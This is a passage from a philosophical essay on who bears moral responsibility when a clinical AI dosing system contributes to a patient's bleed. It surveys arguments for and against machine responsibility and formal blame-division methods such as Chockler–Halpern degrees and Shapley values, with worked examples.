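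That last claim is a prediction about people, and it looks doubtful. Strasser mentions lost travellers who blame Google Maps. They may be wrong to do so, but the reason would have to be something the machine lacks, whatever onlookers feel. The claim about awareness is safer, at least for a dosing system, which has no representation of itself as something that decides. A conversational model can describe its own decisions fluently, and there is no agreed way to find out whether any awareness lies behind the description. The claim may be true of such models too, but it needs more support than Verdicchio and Perin give it.

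People who deny that a machine can be responsible do not conclude that a harmful machine should be left alone. Courts sometimes find that an offender was not responsible because of severe mental illness but is still dangerous, and impose security measures without blaming him. Similarly, a hospital or regulator could suspend, reprogram or destroy a dosing system that has caused a bleed, to prevent another. Hardly anyone would object to that, and much of the dispute about machine responsibility is about whether such measures count as holding the machine responsible.

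### Punishment

Sparrow argues that an autonomous weapon can't be blamed because nothing can be responsible unless others can punish it and it can suffer. This objection applies equally to a dosing system. Strasser accepts it as a serious difficulty for her own proposal. She says that nobody has any idea what a sanction for an artificial agent would be, and that without consequences it is unclear what calling the agent responsible would mean.

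The premise about suffering is the most open to challenge. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) points out that people punish companies with fines, although a company is unlikely to respond as a guilty person would. He suggests that something can suffer the consequences of a punishment without experiencing suffering. Champagne replies in *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility* that this uses "suffer" in two different senses. He sides with Sparrow and thinks an agent with nothing vital to lose may have no values.

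Champagne is right about the word, but the example of companies doesn't depend on it. Fines do change what companies do. The trouble with the example is that a fine on a company reaches people. Shareholders lose money, and managers may lose their jobs. The only parties a penalty on a dosing system could reach in this way are its developer and perhaps the hospital that runs it, so the penalty would fall on them rather than on the system.

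### Moral understanding

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that AI systems cannot be responsible for clinical decisions. It bases this argument on the work of Edmund Pellegrino, a physician who wrote about the moral foundations of medicine. Pellegrino held that a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility, and the paper argues that AI systems do none of these things.

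Pellegrino also divided clinical judgement into three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. The paper accepts that AI systems help determine what can be done. To decide what should be done, a clinician needs the practical wisdom to weigh medical facts together with the patient's values. In the blood thinner case, the system calculated a dose to keep clotting within a range, but it did not address whether a frail woman with failing kidneys should risk a bleed at all.

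The paper adds that clinicians publicly commit to caring for the sick and respond face to face to a person who is suffering. These are good reasons not to let a machine replace the doctor, but they are too strict as conditions for bearing any responsibility. A laboratory technician who mislabels a blood sample is partly responsible for the wrong treatment that follows, even though he never meets the patient.

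A technician understands that a mislabelled sample could hurt someone. *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) includes this understanding in the knowledge condition, which requires an agent to know what its action will bring about and to recognise the result as a harm. People excuse young children, even when the children act freely and on purpose, because they do not fully grasp harm.

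A dosing system clearly fails this test. It receives a kidney value and targets a clotting range, and nothing in it represents a bleed as bad for anyone. Conversational models are harder to dismiss because they can explain at length why a bleed would be bad. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* holds that they merely mimic rational thinking, and that larger datasets or more sophisticated designs would not help because clinical knowledge is more contextual than statistical. But this claim about what clinicians know does not establish that a model could never learn it.

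According to *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, a review of AI in gastroenterology, AI has no moral agency or intentionality, and ultimate responsibility should stay with clinicians and institutions however the technology develops. There may be practical reasons for such a rule. But if the reason is that machines lack certain abilities, the rule should depend on whether later machines have them.

### Objections to the way the question is put

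In *Moral agency without responsibility?*, Fritz, Brandt and colleagues object to calling machines agents at all. They examine the accounts of three philosophers of technology, Luciano Floridi, Deborah Johnson and Peter-Paul Verbeek, and argue that a sound description of people using computers has to distinguish human action from the effects of a device. Calling both "agency" blurs this distinction, so the description is already wrong before anyone assigns responsibility.

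This is a fair warning against concluding that something is responsible because it is called an "agent". A defender of shared accountability could drop the word and say only that the system pursues a target and adjusts its behaviour to reach it, but would still have to explain why that should make anything responsible.

Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, asks what people mean when they say AI creates a responsibility gap in medicine. He draws on the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, who holds that someone has to answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to prevent it, even if they are not to blame. A lorry driver who hits a child through no fault of his own owes the family an explanation and an apology. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase behind it owes neither, according to Kiener, because there is no obligation to guard against breaking vases.

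Doctors have an obligation to prevent harm to their patients. If responsibility in medicine means having to answer for harm, a doctor who acts on a wrong AI diagnosis is still responsible, and there is no responsibility gap. She may have a good answer, such as that the tool was more accurate than she was. People who still see a gap must think that patients are owed something more, such as a minimum level of accuracy or more of a doctor's time. Giubilini concludes that in either case the dispute is about the obligations of health professionals and health systems.

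Giubilini's argument weakens the main motive for giving the machine a share of responsibility. In variant B, the doctor may be blameless and still have to answer for the bleed, so less responsibility is left over than it first seemed. But the argument does not show that a machine cannot be responsible. Giubilini treats it as obvious that a tool cannot be. He also considers only cases where a human makes the final decision and explicitly sets aside Strasser's cases of distributed responsibility, so his argument does not cover variant C.

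### Agency without mental states

Floridi and Sanders argued in 2004 that a moral agent does not need a mind. *Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) restates their conditions for moral agency. The agent has to interact with its surroundings and with other agents, regulate its own actions to a significant extent, and be able to learn, meaning that it can change the rules it acts by. A dosing system might qualify if it adjusted itself to the results on its ward, but not if its rules stayed fixed after installation.

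Floridi's approach focuses on whoever is affected by an action. Observers can judge whether that person is better or worse off without knowing what anyone intended. This helps explain how a mindless system could do something morally bad, but it does not show that the system is responsible. Giubilini notes that, as Floridi and Sanders understand moral agency, something can be a moral agent without being responsible.

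Floridi's later work offers a way to get from agency to responsibility. It deals with harms that result from acts that are each harmless on their own. Variant B could be such a case: the laboratory sends its results to the dosing system, a designer keeps the doctor's screen uncluttered, and the doctor signs what looks like a routine order. Floridi proposes that every agent who helped cause the harm should be fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, unless they can show that they were not involved. He models this on neural networks, which learn by passing information about an error backwards so that each connection can change.

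He illustrates the idea with two Dutch court cases. Dutch law allows two cyclists to ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the Supreme Court held all three cyclists in such a group fully responsible, because any of them could easily have put things right. In 1931, when a fourth ship moored alongside three others where the limit was three, the same court held only the fourth responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to move.

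Floridi allows programs to be among the responsible agents, which seems to be what the shared-accountability view needs. But by default each agent bears the whole responsibility, so adding the dosing system to the list would not reduce the doctor's responsibility. Floridi allows exceptions in which responsibility varies with each agent's ability to avoid the harm. Such an exception might reduce the doctor's responsibility in variant B because she had little chance to prevent the bleed, but that would be true whether or not the system was on the list.

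Floridi's account also depends partly on agents knowing the rule in advance. Cyclists who know that all three will pay a fine watch one another. A dosing system, however, changes its behaviour because its developer retrains it or because its learning procedure responds to new data. Calling the system responsible in Floridi's sense therefore amounts to saying that it needs correction. Verdicchio and Perin would agree that it does, but deny that this makes it responsible.

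### Degrees of moral agency

Strasser openly presupposes that moral agency comes in degrees, so her argument does not require a full moral agent. She cites, among others, the philosopher James Moor, who distinguishes agents that merely have an ethical influence from implicit and explicit ethical agents. On this view, a machine might have minimal moral agency without being conscious.

Strasser tests the idea on the case of an adult acting with a child. The adult bears more of the responsibility because adults can choose from more actions, intervene more often and foresee more of the consequences. She points out that machines can process more data than people, and faster, and that people often cannot predict what a machine will do. In these respects the machine is more like the adult than the child, and she considers it possible that it should sometimes bear more responsibility than the human.

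An older child is more blameworthy than a younger one because it understands more, not because it thinks faster or remembers more. So even if moral agency comes in degrees, a machine that processes data very well could still have none, just as a pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any accountant but cannot commit fraud. Strasser leaves open whether a machine's failure to meet the more demanding conditions should outweigh its superior abilities. It surely should for a dosing system that has no concept of harm.

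She also points out that when someone uses a tool and circumstances reduce their responsibility, nobody can assign the remainder to the tool. The same caution seems right for minimal agents, so the doctor's excuse in variant B would not make the system responsible.

### Being responsible and being held responsible

Tigard's defence of artificial moral responsibility relies on distinctions drawn by the philosophers Gary Watson and David Shoemaker. Shoemaker separates three senses of responsibility, which Giubilini explains as follows.

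- **Attributability.** An act is attributable to someone if it reflects their character or values. A driver who speeds home to watch a football match and runs someone over has shown too little concern for other people's safety.
- **Answerability.** Someone is answerable for an act if it is connected with their own judgements in such a way that others can expect them to give their reasons.
- **Accountability.** Someone is accountable if others may demand an explanation or impose blame or a penalty because the act broke an expectation on which their relationship depends. Shoemaker's example is a husband who cheats on his wife. For a doctor, the corresponding expectation is that she will protect her patient from harm.

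Kiener's version of answerability is somewhat different, since it rests on causing a harm that one had an obligation to prevent.

Tigard contrasts two views of how people come to be responsible. On one view, responsibility is an objective property, and people should blame only those who have it. On the other, which goes back to P. F. Strawson's 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, the practice of holding one another responsible comes first, and being responsible depends on it. Tigard does not fully commit to either view. He grants that on the natural picture only adult humans are moral agents, but argues that people can adapt their practices to machines, for example by using sanctions to shape a system's behavior. He admits that this falls short of the responsibility people ascribe to one another, and he thinks sanctions are less likely to work on a system that has surpassed humans in general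 intelligence.

Champagne replies that being held responsible is not the same as being responsible. He imagines that officials in China wrongly accuse a tourist of spying, and that over a billion people then blame the tourist because of a television broadcast. Their blame cannot make the tourist know where a secret briefcase is. Likewise, Champagne argues, blaming a robot cannot give it the mental states that would make it blameworthy.

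The example refutes the view that blame is correct simply because enough people share it, but a follower of Strawson need not hold that view. The practice of blaming has its own standards. They excuse people who did not know what they were accused of knowing, so by these standards the public is wrong about the tourist. They also exempt those who cannot understand what others demand of them, and would therefore exempt the dosing system, without any appeal to a property that exists independently of the practice.

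Champagne also describes a woman in Quebec who worked as a nurse for twenty years before officials found that she had no nursing degree and dismissed her. He takes this to show that people care whether someone is a real nurse, however well she performs. But being a real nurse depends on recognition by a professional body, so the example supports Tigard at least as much as Champagne.

Responding to Champagne, Tigard (2021) says in *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* that AI is not close enough to humans in kind to bear the same sorts of responsibility. That concession makes his position more plausible but less useful to a defender of shared accountability. If the doctor's responsibility and the system's are of different sorts, they are not shares of a single whole, and the system could be responsible in its own way without relieving the doctor of any responsibility.

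### The comparison with companies

Companies and hospitals are not sentient, yet people hold them responsible, for instance when a hospital leaves a ward short of staff. List (2021) compares organised groups with AI systems because both are non-human, goal-directed agents that make a difference to the social world. He tentatively argues that AI systems, like companies, might under certain conditions qualify as responsible moral agents. He discusses consciousness only when considering whether AI systems might deserve a stronger moral status, a possibility he regards as very hypothetical.

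Courtenage summarises Philip Pettit's three conditions for responsibility. An autonomous agent must face a choice that may do good or harm, have the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and have the control to choose between them. A hospital can meet these conditions through its committees and policies. The dosing system in variant C faces a choice that can harm someone and has some control over the order, but it fails the second condition because it cannot judge whether the options are good or bad for the patient.

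Courtenage doubts that machines can meet even the condition about control. A company has policies and voting procedures that let it compare options and act on its choice, but its choices also depend on those of its human members. A machine has no members, and its designers have fixed the beliefs and desires from which it chooses. Courtenage compares it to a victim of secret manipulation, whom people would normally excuse.

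Courtenage makes an exception for machines with a "weak" design, one so general that it leaves the machine enough freedom. This exception could cover many machines. The less designers determine what the learning machines Matthias describes come to do, the less those machines resemble victims of manipulation. Courtenage's argument is therefore strongest when applied to a dosing system with fixed rules, whose developer is an obvious candidate for responsibility anyway.

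Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, explains that List wants regulators to permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is designed to be moral or an agreement transfers the responsibility to someone else. List's proposal does not rely on present systems being responsible. Da Silva thinks requiring AI to be moral is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. He adds that transfer agreements can fill a responsibility gap only by applying rules for group responsibility that are already independently justified.

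### Whether joining a doctor makes a difference

According to the shared-accountability view, the system is responsible only jointly with the doctor. This could simply mean that neither could have produced the outcome alone. If a hospital committee approves a drug by majority vote, no member could have approved it alone, but those who voted in favour are responsible for the approval. Similarly, one of Floridi's cyclists riding alone would have done nothing wrong. Joining others can clearly change what someone is responsible for.

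But the committee members and the cyclists could all be responsible for things before they joined with others. The committee may also need vote-counting software to reach a decision, and nobody thinks this makes the software responsible. The view depends on the stronger claim that joining a human can make something capable of responsibility when it wasn't before.

Children are not an example of agents who can be blamed only when they act with others. A nine-year-old who helps an adult steal may deserve a little of the blame, but she would also deserve a little if she stole alone. How much she deserves depends on what she understands, which doesn't change when the adult leaves.

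Variant B gives the defender a better case. The dosing system had received the latest kidney result, and the doctor understood what a bleed would mean for the patient. Together they had the knowledge the condition requires, although neither had all of it alone. Similarly, if one nurse knows about a patient's allergy and another gives the drug, people may reasonably blame the hospital for failing to bring together what its staff knew. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) defends the view that certain organised groups can be responsible over and above their members. Perhaps the doctor and the system form such a group, and the pair is responsible for the bleed.

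The doctor and the system hardly seem organised enough to bear responsibility as a group. A hospital has procedures that can lead to a decision no single member would have chosen. In variant B, the pair's decision is just the doctor's signature, and in variant C it is the system's order unless the doctor cancels it. The people who could have brought the kidney result and the doctor's understanding together were the screen's designers, who belong to the hospital or the developer.

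Even if a clinician and an AI system formed a group agent, the system would not automatically bear a share of the group's responsibility. List denies that group responsibility reduces to the responsibility of individuals, so on this view one could not find a member's share by dividing up the group's. At a workshop in July 2025, listed in the University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), the philosopher David Storrs-Fox asked whether a mixed human–AI group agent can be blameworthy. One could hold that the group can be blameworthy but its AI member cannot. This position follows naturally from Courtenage's account, on which a group's responsibility comes from its human members.

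Keles (2025), in *Distributed Virtue and the Phantom Agent*, treats the two questions as one. She introduces the "phantom agent", a category for AI systems that are neither mere tools nor full moral agents but decisively shape moral outcomes. She describes responsibility both as an emergent property of the human–AI system and as distributed across its components. But an emergent property may not belong to the components at all. A traffic jam can move backwards along a road while every car in it moves forwards, and no car has a share of the backward movement. If responsibility is distributed, each component must be able to hold some of it, and putting AI systems in a category between tool and agent does not show that they can.

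### The three senses applied to the dosing system

The proposed dose was too high because the system gives too little weight to the latest kidney result, so in a thin sense the error reflects what the system is like. Attributability also requires the error to express what the agent values, as speeding home for a football match does. A low weight on one variable is not a lack of concern for the patient. It might be evidence that the developer lacked concern, if the developer knew about the weakness and released the system anyway. A conversational model that consistently put convenience ahead of safety would be a harder case, because it can at least state and apply evaluations.

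The dosing system isn't answerable either, because it makes no judgements that it could give reasons for. A conversational model could offer reasons, but Champagne cites roboticists who warn that the components that produce a robot's explanations may not be the ones that produce its actions. If Porter and colleagues are right that AI systems have tasks but no duties, neither kind of system meets Kiener's condition of having an obligation to prevent the harm. The doctor meets it in variants A and B because she signed the order and had a duty to protect her patient, even if she has a good answer in variant B.

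The system in variant C is not accountable in Shoemaker's sense, because it is not party to a relationship in which the patient could expect anything of it or blame it for letting her down. A present system would count as accountable if the word meant only that others can impose consequences after an error, since the hospital could withdraw its permission to place orders and the developer could retrain it. By that definition, an infusion pump that the hospital takes out of use because it runs too fast would also be accountable. The patient can expect something of the doctor, the hospital and the developer, and retraining the system would not settle what they owe her for the bleed.

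## How the shares could be worked out

If the dosing system can bear a share of the responsibility, whoever investigates the bleed would have to decide how large that share is. Philosophers have proposed criteria for comparing the parties, and computer scientists formulas that give each party a number. Most of these methods can also divide responsibility among humans, so they could be useful even if no machine can bear any.

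### Abilities and roles

In *Distributed responsibility in human–machine interactions*, Strasser uses two kinds of criteria to divide responsibility. The first is how well each party shows it can foresee its partner's actions and their consequences, and step in to change those consequences. The second is social roles, such as parent and child or teacher and student, which settle much of the division before the interaction begins.

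Dividing responsibility by role usually gives much the same result as dividing it by ability, because roles tend to reflect abilities. Where the results differ, Strasser thinks role may deserve more weight. For example, an adult bears more of the responsibility than a child, even when the child has a skill the adult lacks at that moment.

In variant C, the shares depend on which criterion is used. The system might deserve the larger share on speed and data handling, which Strasser counts in favour of machines, but it deserves none under existing roles, which treat every machine as a tool. But a doctor's role doesn't rest on ability alone. Even if a machine is faster, her patient still relies on her, and she still has the duty of care she accepted when she took the job.

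Even when the criteria agree, they show only which party bears more responsibility. An inquiry might use them to conclude that the doctor bears more than the system, but not to decide whether her share is 60 per cent or 95.

Strasser also doubts that responsibility divides like a pizza, with the size of each slice set by the number of people sharing it. Suppose two nurses each mistakenly give a patient a dose of sedative that would have killed him on its own. The other's mistake does not make either nurse only half responsible. If each had given half of a fatal dose, it would be more plausible that each is less responsible. But that would be because each did less, and the same would apply if a faulty pump had delivered the other half. So even if the dosing system did bear some responsibility, the doctor would not necessarily bear any less.

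### Nyholm's questions on a ward

Nyholm lists five questions for finding out which humans are most responsible for what an automated car or a military robot does. With little change, the same questions apply to AI systems used on a hospital ward.

| Question | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supervises the system while it works? | The doctor | The doctor | The doctor, from a distance |
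| Who can stop or overrule it? | The doctor | The doctor | The doctor, if she notices the order in time |
| Whose preferences about dosing does it follow? | The hospital's and the developer's | The hospital's and the developer's | The hospital's and the developer's |
| Who has the best view of what it is doing? | The doctor, who can see both the dose and the kidney result | The hospital or the developer | Whoever monitors orders across the ward |
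| Who understands roughly how it works? | The developer | The developer | The developer |

Nyholm adds that ownership and professional roles matter, since people can be responsible for things they do not directly control. A hospital that owns the system has duties even when none of its managers is on the ward.

The question about preferences matters more than it may seem, because someone had to decide how much risk of bleeding to accept to prevent a clot, and the system applies that decision to every patient. Giubilini describes designers deliberately building moral values into a device, an approach that spreads responsibility between the developers and the clinicians who use it.

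The answers in the table point to different people, and Nyholm does not say how to weigh them. This is a particular problem when the people involved do not work together. The doctor uses the system to treat a patient, while the developer uses it to provide a service to the hospital, and the two may never have spoken. If they belonged to one team, its leader could answer for how their work fitted together. Without a common leader, an inquiry could identify everyone involved and still have no satisfactory way to divide the responsibility among them. It might also give each of them so little blame that the total seemed far too small for the harm.

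This objection is strongest at the boundary between the hospital and the developer. The hospital has a hierarchy, and the doctor and her managers do work together. But variant B depends on who left the kidney result off the screen, which could have been either the hospital or the developer. An inquiry can still use the questions to decide whom to interview. The questions also concern only humans, so they cannot be used to assign the system a share.

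### Counting the changes that would be needed

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern propose a score, called the degree of responsibility, for how much an outcome depended on a particular event. An event that was not a cause scores 0. An event that helped to cause the outcome scores 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different before the outcome depended on that event.

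The main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, no single vote made the difference. Five voters would have to switch sides before any remaining vote for the winner became decisive, so each vote scores 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the winner's six votes is already decisive and scores 1.

In variant A, the system's error and the doctor's signature were both necessary for the bleed. Nothing else has to change for either to be decisive, so each scores 1. The scores add up to 2, so they are not shares of a whole. If a pharmacist also had to approve the order, the approval would score 1 as well, and the other two scores would stay at 1. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for this measure.

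Suppose instead that the doctor had already planned the same excessive dose. The system's error would no longer be decisive, because her plan would have led to the same order. The error would be decisive only if one other thing, her plan, were different, so it scores 1/2. Her plan also scores 1/2 by the same reasoning. Her signature still scores 1, since no order goes through without it. The formula scores individual events and has no rule for combining the doctor's two scores into one.

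The result also depends on how detailed the description is. Chockler and Halpern imagine two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. A simple description, in which the bottle breaks if either child throws, gives each throw 1/2. A description that includes whose rock hit the bottle can give Suzy's throw 1 and Billy's 0. Similarly, if an inquiry recorded that the dose on the order came from the system, not the doctor's plan, the system's error could return to 1 and her plan could drop to 0.

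The score also doesn't measure the size of a contribution. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a porch that can hold 999 pounds collapses because one person has left 900 pounds of garbage on it and another has left 100. They give each person 1/2, but by their own definition each should score 1, because the porch would have held if either load had been missing. They suggest weighting the parties by how much each dumped, but that doesn't help here, because the weights make a difference only when something else has to change first. The doctor and the system in variant A were also both necessary, so the formula cannot be used to tell whose mistake was worse.

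*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), a survey of such measures, notes that the numbers can rank causes by importance even if they have no meaning in themselves. In variant A, however, they do not rank the causes.

Chockler and Halpern account for what a party knew with a separate measure, the degree of blame. It is the party's average degree of responsibility across all the situations it considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows who. The man with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each man has a degree of blame of 1/10.

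They apply this to a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor had no idea of the danger, his degree of blame is 0. If he should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure, his degree of blame is high. The degree of blame therefore depends on whether an inquiry uses what the doctor believed or what he ought to have believed. In variant A, the kidney result on the screen is a strong reason to use what the doctor ought to have believed. In variant B, the inquiry would first have to decide, without help from the formula, whether good practice required the doctor to look for a newer result.

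The dosing system has no beliefs about whether its patient might bleed, so it is unclear what an inquiry should enter for it. The inquiry could use the estimate that a well-designed system would have made, but the result might then measure how far the developer fell short.

### Dividing the blame of a group

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, first assess the group's blame and then divide it among the members. They imagine 100 fishermen beside a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of the fishermen overfish. Each expects ten others to overfish and concludes that his own catch makes no difference. Judged individually, each fisherman has almost no blame, but the group is clearly to blame for the loss of the fish.

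Friedenberg and Halpern ask how much less likely the bad outcome would have been if the group had coordinated, and reduce the blame if coordinating would have been burdensome. They then divide the resulting blame using the Shapley value, a method the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing out the gains from cooperation. Each party's share is the amount it adds when the parties join the group one at a time, averaged over every possible order of joining.

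They choose this method because it is the only one that meets three requirements:

- The shares add up to the blame of the whole group.
- Swapping the parties' names makes no difference.
- A party that adds at least as much to every possible group in one scenario as in another gets at least as large a share in the first.

The cost of acting differently can greatly change an individual's degree of blame. In one of their examples, a committee rejects a bill that everyone agrees should pass. Two members who voted no have the same beliefs about their colleagues, but changing her vote would have cost the first member 2,000 units and the second 500. Their degrees of blame are about 0.07 and 0.12. This fits the blood thinner case well, because reading a number on the screen takes the doctor almost no time, while searching for a result she has no reason to expect takes time away from her other patients.

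An invented example shows how the division might work for a doctor and an AI system. It ignores costs and divides the risk of a bleed directly. Friedenberg and Halpern allow this, since they say that the Shapley value can also divide other measures of group blame. Suppose that the risk is 0 with neither of them, and also 0 with the AI alone, because its proposals have no effect without a signature. The risk is 0.04 with the doctor alone and 0.10 when she uses the AI.

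If the AI joins first, it adds nothing and the doctor then adds 0.10. If the doctor joins first, she adds 0.04 and the AI then adds 0.06. Averaging the two orders gives:

- AI: (0 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.03
- Doctor: (0.10 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.07

Together, the doctor and the AI produce 0.06 more risk than the sum of what each produces alone. This extra risk is split equally, so the AI's share is 0.03 and the doctor's is 0.07, which includes the 0.04 she produces by herself. The AI has no share alone but acquires one by working with a human, which seems to be exactly what the shared-accountability view requires.

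The equal split of the joint term comes from the requirement that the parties' names make no difference to their shares. Someone who thinks only the doctor could understand the danger would reject it, and could assign all 0.06 to her. The formula would also give 0.03 to a misprinted dosing chart, if doctors who used the chart had the same risks. The calculation assumes that both parties can hold a share, so it cannot be evidence that the AI can hold one.

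Now suppose the AI makes the doctor safer on average, so that the risk with both is 0.02. The AI adds no risk if it joins first, and it reduces the risk by 0.02 if it joins second. Its share is −0.01 and the doctor's is 0.03, even though the AI's error contributed to this patient's bleed. A negative share appears only when the method divides the risk itself. Friedenberg and Halpern's own measure never gives one, because they assume that a larger group can always do whatever a smaller one could have done.

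Friedenberg and Halpern also report an objection by the philosopher David Cooper, who argued that collective responsibility cannot always be divided among individuals. He compared it to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine, so no ingredient has a definite share of it. Cooper would presumably say the same about the joint term of 0.06 and reject the requirement that the shares add up to the whole.

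### What the other party would have done

To work out the risk with the doctor alone, an inquiry has to assume what would happen in place of the AI. The example above assumes that the AI is absent. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) instead assumes that a party outside the group does everything it can to prevent the harm.

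In one example, two automated cars approach a snowy junction and will certainly crash if neither brakes. Each car might fail to stop even if it brakes, with a 20 per cent chance for the first and 60 per cent for the second. If neither brakes, the method gives the first car a responsibility of 0.64 and the second 0.24, because the first had a better chance of stopping. The total is 0.88 because there was a 0.12 chance that both cars would have braked, failed to stop and crashed anyway, and nobody is responsible for that part.

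The choice of baseline can reverse the result for the doctor and the AI. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk is 0.02 if the AI errs but the doctor checks its proposal carefully, and 0.01 if the AI proposes the best dose, whether or not she checks.

| | Left-out party is absent | Left-out party does its best |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with neither in the group | 0 | 0.01 |
| Risk with only the AI in the group | 0 | 0.02 |
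| Risk with only the doctor in the group | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Risk with both in the group | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| AI's share | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Doctor's share | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The risk with both is the same in each column, but the doctor has the larger share in one and the AI in the other. One baseline measures the effect of bringing the AI onto the ward, and the other measures the effect of the AI and the doctor falling short of their best. Both are reasonable, so an inquiry has to decide which effect matters before it can calculate the shares.

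The starting case, with neither clinician nor AI, also carries risk. A patient who gets no blood thinner cannot bleed from it, but she may have a clot. If the calculation counted clots as well as bleeds, this case might have the highest risk of the four cases.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that methods based on the Shapley value tend to give more blame to whoever contributes more to a task. An AI that drafts every order on a ward could be given more blame simply because it does most of the work. Qi and colleagues instead compare the AI-assisted system with one in which humans decide everything, and count only an increase in errors as blameworthy. They also reduce the blame if the AI saves costs. In the blood thinner example, the increase is 0.06 when the risk with both is 0.10, and there is no blame when the risk with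 both is 0.02. They are therefore assessing the hospital's decision to deploy the AI.

### Average risk and the single patient

An AI that lowers the average risk can still harm a particular patient. Suppose 1,000 patients receive the blood thinner, and 40 would bleed with the doctor alone but only 20 do with the doctor and the AI. The AI may have protected 20 patients and harmed none, or it may have protected 25 and harmed 5 who would have been fine without it. The averages are the same either way, so we can't tell from them whether the elderly woman is one of the 5. *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value* (2022) likewise points out that a common way of using Shapley values can calculate the average effect of different inputs but cannot explain an individual change.

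Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer, Joe, whose insecticide raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 per cent. A cold costs Glenn $300, so before anyone falls ill, the spraying costs him $30 on average. Once he has a cold, there is a one-in-three chance that he would not have caught it without the spraying. Joe's degree of blame is then 1/3, which suggests damages of $100.

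The same reasoning works for the blood thinner when the risk with the doctor and the AI together is 0.10. Of every 100 patients who bleed, 40 would have bled with the doctor alone, so there is a 60 per cent chance that a given patient bled because the doctor used the AI. This assumes that the AI never prevents a bleed. When the risk with both is 0.02, that assumption must be false, and the inquiry would need to find out what the doctor would have prescribed for this patient without the AI.

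Qi and colleagues address this question for systems that decide by themselves when they are confident and otherwise pass the case to a human, which is close to variant C with an added warning. If a human deciding alone would have avoided the error, they assign responsibility to the AI and to whoever designed the mechanism for asking for help. If the human would have made the same error and the AI asked for help, the human is responsible. Qi and colleagues judge the AI by what it ought to have done, so if it did not ask, the AI and the designer are responsible even though asking would have changed nothing.

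This is one of the few formal methods that explicitly treat an AI as responsible, but it does not divide the responsibility between the AI and the designer. A critic of shared accountability could assign all of it to the designer without changing the rest of the method.

### From contribution to blame

Scores of this kind already exist for simulated patients. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024), Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues simulated a clinician and an AI treating a patient with sepsis in intensive care. In each round the AI recommended one of eight treatments, and the clinician could override it. In one simulation the treatment failed after the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation. If she had overridden the AI and given drugs to raise the patient's blood pressure, the treatment would have had an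 82 per cent chance of succeeding.

Part of that difference came from the effect on the patient's condition, and part from how the clinician and the AI would have acted in later rounds. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the clinician could have foreseen the effect on the patient but perhaps not the AI's later decisions. On that assumption, she would receive 73.5 per cent of the blame for her choice. They do not assign the other 26.5 per cent to the AI. That portion reflects an effect she could not foresee, which is a reason to blame her less. Blaming anyone else for it would require a separate argument.

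They also varied how much the clinician trusted the AI. The more she trusted it, the smaller her share of the effect that passed through later decisions, and with complete trust her share fell to zero. This makes sense as a measure of influence, because a clinician who accepts all of the AI's decisions doesn't change any of them. But it would be perverse as a measure of blame, because a clinician could reduce her share by no longer checking the orders.

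Chockler and Halpern say their definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions, both of which matter for moral judgement. Mu and Najib likewise say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility. The formulas must be combined with judgements about what each party knew, what it owed the patient, and whether it could understand that duty, and who deserves blame depends mostly on those judgements.

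Using the formulas on a real ward also requires separating the doctor's contribution from the AI's, but *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that such contributions rarely separate cleanly. It contrasts a reviewer who uses AI to polish her own opinion with a journalist who adopts an AI's framing of the facts without an editor checking it. A doctor who has used the dosing system for years may fall between the two. Her idea of a normal dose may come partly from the system's past proposals, so even an order she writes by herself would not show how she would have prescribed if she had never used the system.

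## How much control the clinician has over the joint decision

On the shared-accountability view, the doctor is partly responsible because the dosing system's proposal has no effect until she signs it or lets it stand. That is a good reason only if signing is a free and informed choice. If she has no time to do anything else, or if nothing on the screen would make a careful doctor hesitate, she completes the order by signing but decides very little.

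### Control over the advice and control over the treatment

Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) argue in *Artificial intelligence in health care* that clinical AI weakens both the control condition and the knowledge condition, even when a clinician makes the final decision. Their example is AI Clinician, an experimental system from Imperial College London for treating sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. For every four-hour period, it recommends how much fluid to give and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. It uses 48 items from the patient's electronic record, and its developers trained it to avoid deaths, without setting a target blood pressure.

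Habli and colleagues accept that a clinician who decides whether to follow such a recommendation meets both conditions for that final choice. But she has handed the earlier step of interpreting the data to the system. She cannot change how it interprets the data while it runs, and she cannot be sure that its conclusions reflect her aims for the patient.

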